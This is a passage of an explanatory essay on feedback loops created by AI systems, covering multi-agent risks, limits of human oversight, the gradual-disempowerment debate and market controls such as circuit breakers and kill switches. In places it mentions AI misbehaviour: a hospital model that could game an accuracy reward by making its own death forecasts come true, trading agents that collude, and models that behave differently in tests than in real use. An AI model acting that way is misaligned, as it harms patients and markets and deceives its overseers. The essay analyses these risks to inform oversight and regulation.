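*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats interactions between AI agents as a distinct source of risk. It describes three ways groups of agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven risk factors, including "destabilising dynamics" such as feedback loops, cycles, chaotic behaviour and sudden shifts after a small change in conditions. Agents can also change each other's environment, so that each faces situations unlike those in its training.

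Hammond and colleagues discuss correlated failures under another risk factor, network effects. Agents built on the same model may share a weakness and fail together, even if they never interact. The two problems can also combine, as when agents make the same mistake and then react to its effect on prices. The report mainly classifies and illustrates risks, so it helps investigators decide what to look for but doesn't estimate how likely each failure is.

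### Human oversight inside the loop

Many institutions try to manage these risks by having a person approve an AI system's decisions or stop it when something goes wrong. But the overseer is also part of the loop, because the system affects what she sees and how she works, and her decisions may become its training data.

**Speed.** An overseer who needs five minutes for each case can review 96 in an eight-hour day. If the AI agents decide 10,000 cases a day, she sees fewer than 1 per cent of them. Delay matters even more in a runaway loop. A deviation that grows by 10 per cent a round is about 300 times as large after 60 rounds. Managers have over a year to intervene before then if each round takes a week, but only one minute if each takes a second. During the Flash Crash, firms that switched to manual trading couldn't keep up.

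Competition can make this worse by putting institutions that review carefully at a disadvantage. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will have reason to remove human judgement if they see it as an expensive bottleneck. This is a prediction about a future with much more capable AI, but firms already have this incentive when they lose business by waiting for approval.

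**Over-reliance.** Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions. An attentive reviewer catches 300, leaving 200. After months of mostly correct advice, she pays less attention and catches only 50, leaving 450. Her manager sees her overrule the model much less often and may conclude that it has improved. If engineers retrain the model using her approvals as correct answers, they also train it on the 450 errors she missed.

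People can be more willing to defer to a machine than to another person, as Glickman and Sharot's face experiment showed. Yasseri and colleagues add that organisational rules can give a machine's output authority. For example, an employee who has to justify disagreeing with a model, but not agreeing with it, has a reason to agree.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude for those that risked distorting a person's view of reality or values, or leading them to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users gave the riskier conversations higher approval ratings, so a company that trained a model on those ratings could reinforce the problem. These users were members of the public seeking help, and professional reviewers might behave differently.

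People who stop doing a task may become worse at checking it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for finding growths in the bowel. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before the tool was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

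This is a large fall, but the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so changes in workload or patients could have contributed. The study measured how doctors performed without the tool, and they may still find more growths with it. But when the tool fails, oversight depends on their unaided performance. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a loop that could follow from such losses, where delegation weakens people's abilities, making further delegation look sensible.

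**Evidence that AI has selected or written.** An overseer with too many cases to review may ask a model to summarise them or pick out the riskiest. Suppose 1,000 decisions include ten serious errors, and the model recognises four of them as risky and includes those four in the 20 cases it sends for review. The overseer finds all four and thinks the system is working well, but she never sees the other six. A second model might help, but less than expected if it tends to make the same mistakes.

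A model that checks another model's work may also favour writing that resembles its own, as in Xu and colleagues' hiring study. That study did not test reports to an overseer, so it doesn't show how often a model would approve a bad decision. A direct test could give overseers either original records or AI summaries of the same cases, with known errors in both, and compare how many errors they find in each format.

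### The long-run argument

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the composition argument to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their institutions even if each AI system followed its designers' intentions and no AI suddenly seized power.

The argument starts with why institutions serve people. Laws and good intentions matter, but institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a population that broadly consents to being governed. When an institution treats people badly, they can strike, buy elsewhere or refuse to cooperate, which is a form of negative feedback.

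AI could weaken this correction by replacing the people an institution depends on. Suppose 30 per cent of a country's workers go on strike. If people do all the work and each contributes equally, output falls by 30 per cent. If AI systems do 90 per cent of the work, the same strike reduces output by only 3 per cent, so the government has much less reason to negotiate.

Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce each other. As AI takes over more production, the companies that own the AI gain political influence. AI-generated culture may make people more willing to hand over decisions, and governments may use AI to influence opinion, which would make organised resistance harder. Each step could look sensible to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the final loss of control could lead to human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete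 and plausible plan for preventing this loss of control.

People can become disempowered without becoming poor or losing their formal rights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading. It adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. Establishing the danger therefore requires evidence about whether people could take decisions back, as well as evidence that they are delegating more of them.

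The process could begin before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, competition could still favour them. In an 80,000 Hours interview, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, predicts that investors will ask why they should put money into human workers when machines offer better returns.

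### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, objects that people can lose their wages and still have an income. If people own the machines, the profits still go to people, and if AI systems somehow earned money, governments could tax it. Wealth might become extremely concentrated, but some people would remain powerful.

Kulveit replies that both property and taxation depend on the state. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect those investments. Duvenaud, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, gives the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land and had political connections but largely missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also points to kings who once had absolute power and became figureheads.

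These examples show that owning most of a country's wealth does not guarantee lasting control. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and several kings lost theirs through revolution or the threat of it. The examples are therefore weaker evidence that everyone could lose power gradually and without a fight.

The critical notes also argue that convincing versions of the scenario depend on badly aligned AI or end with a small group of people in charge. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and change course if so. One guess in the notes is that all humans losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

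Kulveit disputes how much control these leaders have even now. He expects institutions to align their AI systems with institutional interests, such as growth or national strength, rather than with the people nominally in charge. A prime minister or chief executive may keep her title but mostly approve what the institution's systems recommend. The critics ask why she wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals.

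Much of this disagreement concerns the strength of competition. Suppose two companies use equally obedient AI systems. Both ask their systems to maximise market share, but the second also requires its directors to understand and approve every major decision. If customers leave because approval is slow, the first company will grow faster. The second company's directors may then drop the safeguard, even though they understand the risk and would prefer both companies to have it.

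The critics think such pressure would be manageable because there are few leading companies and countries, and governments can regulate. The paper's defenders see the current AI race as evidence that rivals will struggle to cooperate. The critical notes also describe a scenario that their author found more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, users choose systems that flatter them, and people adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more control.

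Another objection is that gradual problems leave time to respond. Societies would understand the danger better as it developed, and could use advanced AI to help solve it. This is a good reason not to settle every detail now. But to respond, people would need skills, accurate information and political influence, which they would lose in this scenario.

Delegation could also improve decisions. People can be selfish and incompetent, and the critical notes argue that refusing to let a well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on people always making better decisions than AI. For example, a hospital might get better results by letting AI choose treatments while remaining able to detect a decline and replace the system. The disagreement is sharpest over delegation that people could not reverse.

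*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that laws protecting people the economy no longer needs would last only while the penalties they can impose on AI systems remain large compared with what those systems can produce. If AI systems also enforce the law, people's safety depends on the goals of those systems. The paper acknowledges that people might become very cheap to support as the economy grows, and that its assumption that AI systems have insatiable goals could be false.

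### Feedback that corrects errors

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', count the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would counteract the harm. People notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI and other issues in 2023. Jedlička adds that many workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier ones.

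Jedlička also doubts that the same process would unfold everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's government tightly controls its economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. These differences could slow the spread of a harmful arrangement and let countries learn from each other's mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues might answer that competition would push countries towards the same choices, but Jedlička is right that they would need to argue for this.

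But resistance doesn't always correct the problem. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend the industry, which could lead to serious conflict with those it has harmed. A strong response that comes too late can make a system less stable, as in the traffic example with delayed measurements.

Corrective feedback has worked in several loops that researchers have studied. Buyers returned after the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, podcast speakers stopped using "delve" once it became known as a chatbot's word, and residents' crime reports can offset much of the bias in patrol records. Each correction came from people or information that the loop had not fully shaped. An institution that relies on AI for its records, its advice and its checks on both would have fewer such sources of correction.

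Institutions have also absorbed a great deal of automation. Machines replaced most farm workers in industrial countries, but many of those workers or their children found jobs in factories and offices, and employers and governments still needed them. This history is a good reason to doubt predictions that each new technology will leave people powerless. But earlier workers kept their bargaining power by moving to work that machines could not do, so the history is less reassuring about AI that could do both the old jobs and the new ones.

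## Controls that act on the loop

Institutions can also build corrections into a loop. Some controls weaken each part's response or pause the loop. Others make the parts respond differently, or give a model data that its own use has not distorted.

### Lowering the gain

In the earlier market of nervous investors, programs that sold 300 shares for each cent the price fell raised the gain from 0.8 to 1.1, so the fall kept growing. Limiting the programs to 100 shares per cent lowers the gain to 0.9, and the fall eventually stops. But one sale of 1,000 shares still lowers the price by ten cents in all, so a limit can prevent a runaway fall and still allow a lot of damage.

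Position limits cap how much a trader can hold, and so how much it might later have to sell in a hurry. But they can also restrict the buyers who would stop a fall in prices. In the Flash Crash, market makers could absorb only a small part of the large sale, and a stricter limit would have let them absorb even less. Limits on single accounts also don't prevent large sales by many small accounts acting alike. If 1,000 clients each sell 100 shares on the same model's advice, they sell 100,000 shares in total, although no account is large.

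Speed limits give people time to react by delaying runaway growth, but they don't prevent it. A deviation that grows by 10 per cent a round grows by 77 per cent in a minute if each round takes ten seconds, and about 300-fold if each round takes one second. A speed limit can do harm if it makes traders act on old prices, because delay can destabilise a loop, as late traffic information did. Smaller trades based on current prices avoid this problem.

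A regulator could also limit the share of a market, or of a city's drivers, that follows an AI system. In Kohli's simulation of AI agents that manage household savings, the worst falls grew roughly with the square root of the agents' share of the market. Halving that share would therefore reduce those falls by only about 28 per cent. The right limit may also be hard to find, because the best adoption rate in the traffic simulations varied widely between cities and apps.

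Trading firms can check each order before it reaches an exchange. A hard block rejects an order that is too large or too far from the market price, while a soft block gives a warning that the trader can override. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, issued guidance on both after reviewing the lessons of a 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares.

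UK regulators found that the crash began with a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of it. The trader dismissed the warnings about the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A hard block on the whole order would have prevented that sale, but hard blocks can't stop a loop of many small orders.

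### Interrupting the loop

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. In a market, a pause stops sales from lowering prices and triggering more sales, and it gives buyers time to find out what has happened. Prices stabilised after the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, which is encouraging evidence, but nobody knows what they would have done without the pause.

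US exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the rest of the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average.

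The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and the market did not reach the 13 per cent threshold on any of them. The exchanges later concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. But they were assessing their own rule and had only four halts to study.

One objection to trading halts is that people sell sooner when a halt is approaching, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose an investor can sell now at a cost of 1 per cent. If she waits and trading halts first, she expects to lose 5 per cent before she can sell. At a 10 per cent chance of a halt, waiting costs her 0.5 per cent on average, so she waits. At 30 per cent, waiting costs 1.5 per cent, so she sells, and her sale brings the halt closer. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formally modelled this effect in 1994. Trading agents built on the same AI model might all decide to sell at the same point.

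China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day when it fell 7 per cent. On two of the rule's first four trading days, the index hit the second threshold within minutes of trading resuming, and the authorities suspended the rule. Investors were also reacting to bad economic news, so the rule may not have caused all the selling. But its thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US thresholds, so anyone who hoped to sell after the pause had to hurry.

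Market-wide halts also act late. In Kohli's simulation, even the worst falls that agents caused were mostly too small to trigger the 7 per cent halt on their own.

A kill switch stops one program or a group of programs and cancels their waiting orders, while everyone else keeps trading. It is the obvious response to a faulty program but a riskier response to a falling market, because the result depends on what the programs were doing. If they were selling 300 shares for each cent of the fall in the nervous market, switching them off lowers the gain from 1.1 to 0.8 and stops a runaway. If they were buying 300 shares for each cent, switching them off raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.8, and a sale that would have lowered the price by two cents lowers it by five. Before switching off every AI agent in a crisis, a regulator would need to know whether the agents were buying or selling as the price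 fell.

### Breaking up similarity

In the earlier example of four funds, each forced sale lowered the price by $4 but the loss limits were only $3 apart, so one sale set off the next. If the limits were $5 apart, at $97, $92, $87 and $82, the first sale would take the price from $97 to $93 and the second fund would keep its shares.

Slower selling can also stop the cascade, without any change to the limits. Suppose the first fund sells a quarter of its shares each day, each quarter lowers the price by $1, and half of the accumulated effect fades overnight as new buyers arrive. The price then never falls more than $1.88 below $97, so it stays above the second fund's original limit of $94.

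Kohli tested both ideas in the simulation of AI-managed savings, along with several ways of making the agents' opinions more varied. Each test compared two markets with the same clients, opinions and underlying share returns, so only the control differed. Agents managed 5 per cent of the market. The table shows how each control changed the fall that agents caused in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods.

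| Control | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | no clear change |
| Much more personal advice | 6% larger |
| A large amount of random noise in each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different settings for each client's risk controls | 52% smaller |
| Cap on agents' trading when it exceeds 20% of daily volume | 35% smaller |
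| The last three controls together | 63% smaller |

Controls that changed how agents acted worked, but those that changed what agents thought did not. One reason is that the automatic risk controls caused most of the market-wide selling, so making the advice more varied does not stop it. Random noise also made agents trade needlessly. At the highest noise level, their portfolios turned over about 11 times a year, and clients were worse off by the equivalent of 2.3 per cent of their savings a year.

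More personal advice made the falls slightly worse because of how the simulation sets prices. The price moves with the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling, so an extra order moves it less when the imbalance is already large. If two shares have balanced orders and clients sell one unit of each, both prices fall by 1. If shared advice has already left four units of excess buying in one share and four of excess selling in the other, the same sales lower the first price by about 0.27 (from √4 to √3) and the second by about 0.24. The average fall is then about a quarter as large.

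Crowding into the same shares thus partly protected the wider market. When Kohli made the price respond in proportion to the imbalance instead, concentrated opinions no longer did much to reduce market-wide falls. Regulators shouldn't treat this protection as a benefit of relying on one model, because crowding can still badly distort the prices of particular shares.

The best control also depends on the rule that makes agents sell. In markets where every client reduced holdings when volatility rose above a target, varying the settings reduced the worst falls by 65 per cent and spreading trades out reduced them by 19 per cent. Every client saw the same rise in volatility, and spreading trades out did not change that signal. Where every client instead halved holdings after a 15 per cent loss, spreading trades out reduced the worst falls by 34 per cent, while varying the settings had no clear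 effect. Clients already held different mixes of shares and cash, so they reached the 15 per cent limit at different times.

The combined controls reduced the worst falls by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 other sets of assumptions, such as a stronger price response or faster recovery. In a replay of the 2020 crash, they reduced the extra damage that agents did from 8.6 percentage points to about 2.5, although the second figure is very uncertain. None of the tests showed a clear harm or benefit to clients.

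These results all depend on the simulation's assumption that agents' opinions barely change how much each client invests in shares overall. The simulation also leaves out traders who notice that agents are selling slowly and sell ahead of them. Such traders could cancel part of the benefit of spreading trades out. Kohli acknowledges that they could either dampen the falls or profit by trading first.

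Shared risk controls have been dangerous before. Kohli notes that before the crash of October 1987, investors had $60 to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, formulas that limited losses by selling as prices fell. Each investor had good reason to want this protection, but the formulas called for many of them to sell at the same time. A regulator that required every AI adviser to use the same loss limit would create a similar problem. It could instead require a limit for each client but let the settings vary, though firms would then have to explain why they treated similar clients differently.

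### Cleaning the data

Limits and pauses don't correct what a model learns. A retrained model can keep making the same mistake because its own decisions have removed the evidence against it. In the simulations of restaurant recommendations, for example, a venue that went four months without a visit dropped out of the training data and could not return.

Exploration means deliberately collecting the missing evidence. Suppose a recommender makes 10,000 suggestions a month and reserves 1 per cent of them for 50 neglected venues. Each venue gets two suggestions a month, or eight in four months. If people follow a quarter of these suggestions, the chance that a venue gets no visits in that time is 0.75⁸, or about 10 per cent, so most of the venues stay in the data. Exploration is easiest to justify where mistakes do little harm, as with a poor restaurant suggestion. A lender that explored by approving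 people it expected to default could leave some of them with debts they can't repay.

Another remedy is to keep a comparison group that the model does not affect. In the earlier hospital example, doctors withdrew treatment from patients whom a model predicted would die. Suppose the model gives a group of patients an 80 per cent chance of death. If 80 per cent die in hospitals where doctors see the prediction, but only 60 per cent die in similar hospitals where they don't, the model looks accurate in the first hospitals because its predictions are causing deaths.

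Including the comparison group in the training data can also lower the gain, as in the earlier forecasting example. But keeping a group unaffected can be difficult. Doctors move between hospitals, and people who never use a chatbot still hear the words it uses most from those who do. Text from before late 2022 may be the only language comparison that chatbots could not have influenced, and it can't cover anything newer.

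Engineers can also estimate the model's influence and allow for it in training. The simplest example is the correction for police data, which divides each area's recorded crimes by its share of patrols. In the runaway forecasting example, publishing a forecast of 0 and then 1 produces outcomes of 10 and 11.2, so the slope is 1.2 and the stable forecast is −50. With real data, engineers would need many more observations, and the way outcomes respond to the forecast might change long before the forecast got that low.

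Knowing how people will react to its predictions also makes it easier for a model to steer outcomes. If engineers reward the hospital model only for accuracy and it can predict how doctors will react, it could score highest by forecasting death and letting the doctors' reactions make the forecast come true. A model that accounts for its own influence therefore needs a goal that includes what happens to people as well as accuracy.

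### What authorities have done

The US market halts and the EU's main requirements for trading algorithms are both in force. MiFID II, the EU law on financial markets, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have risk controls and limits. Its detailed rules, which have applied since 2018, also require a kill function that can cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. These EU rules apply to each firm separately and were not designed to stop AI agents across a whole market.

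ESMA (2026) published a briefing on 26 February to help national regulators supervise algorithmic trading more consistently. It covers order controls, governance, testing and algorithms bought from other companies, and briefly discusses AI. The briefing is guidance and creates no new legal duties. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* adds that firms don't have to explain why they depart from it, though they should expect regulators to follow it.

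These rules may not cover all trading based on AI advice. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm automatically determines details of an order. This covers an agent that chooses the price or amount and places the order, but probably not an investor who asks a chatbot what to sell and then types in the order herself, even if thousands of others receive the same answer.

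The Bank of England is still exploring market-wide controls for AI agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse (Breeden, 2026). She also asked whether designers could build public policy aims into agents' goals. She did not propose a rule. At the time, trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an agent takes.

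The Bank is studying these questions with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an experiment, launched on 4 June, in which language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. A separate BIS outline with the same title lists the experiment's aims, which include comparing the agents with simple rule-based programs, finding out what makes their behaviour correlated, and testing ways to change it. The results could show which agent designs lead to herding in a simulation, but a real market would also contain people who react to the agents.

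Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has been warning about AI trading agents since 2024. In *Monsters in the deep?*, he argued that they could make markets more efficient in good times but also more brittle and correlated. Kitco's *Bank England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (2024) reports that he wanted firms to test their models extensively against each other before using them. The law firm Ashurst notes that he also called for internal stop limits and human oversight, including kill switches. These were his personal views.

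In October 2025 Hall told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). That month the committee as a whole also called for safeguards to keep pace with the authority that firms give their agents. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

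Other authorities have mostly identified risks or relied on existing powers. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI could lead to herd-like trading and that agents acting for bank customers could speed up bank runs, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. A working group is examining whether to update a voluntary code of conduct for currency trading to account for AI, according to Bloomberg's *AI and 24-Hour Trading Test Rules Governing Currency Markets* (2026). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has not asked for new powers over AI, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses.

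### What regulators would need to monitor

A regulator deciding whether to act would need to know how much business AI agents handle, how similarly they behave and how they respond under stress. No single company can see all of this. A trading firm sees its own orders, an exchange sees the orders sent to it, and a model provider may see the questions its clients ask but not what they buy.

A survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026 gives a rough idea of adoption. Among firms that completed the full version, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Business Quarter adds that 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. But Legal 500 notes that only 105 firms answered the full survey and that the results don't represent the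 whole sector. Counts of firms also don't show how much money the agents control, so one large bank could matter more than dozens of small brokers.

To measure similarity, a regulator needs to combine records from different firms, but it may not need to see any client's trades, because Kohli shows that totals are enough. Suppose each of 1,000 clients counts as +1 on a day when they buy more than they sell and −1 on a day when they sell more than they buy, and that both are equally likely. The square of the daily total averages 1,000 if the clients decide independently and 300,700 if their decisions have an average correlation of 0.3. Dividing 1,000² by that average gives the effective number of independent clients, which is 1,000 in the first case and about 3.3 in the second.

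Firms could total their clients' trades and add random noise to protect privacy. In the simulation, a cap on agents' trading worked as well with the noisy total as with the exact one when there were 10 million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap far too often.

Kohli also built an index from the size of swings in agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. In 80 simulated markets set aside for testing, this index explained 56 per cent of the variation in the markets' worst later falls. The agents' share of the market explained 23 per cent, and concentration among model providers explained almost none. Adding an estimate of the loop gain did not improve the forecast, because the gain was small in nearly all of these markets. The index might therefore be least reliable in the more dangerous markets, which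 the simulation rarely produced.

Records from calm periods have the same weakness, since agents may behave differently in a crisis. Regulators can supplement them with exercises. Breeden describes earlier simulations in which firms made decisions over several rounds, learning each time what others had done, and says AI makes such exercises more important. She also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so good results in an exercise would not guarantee good behavior in a crisis.

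Publishing the measurements could create another shared signal. If a regulator announced that AI agents had become dangerously similar, the agents could read the announcement and sell together. Keeping the figures confidential would reduce that risk but would also prevent investors and outside researchers from checking whether the regulator had measured the danger correctly.
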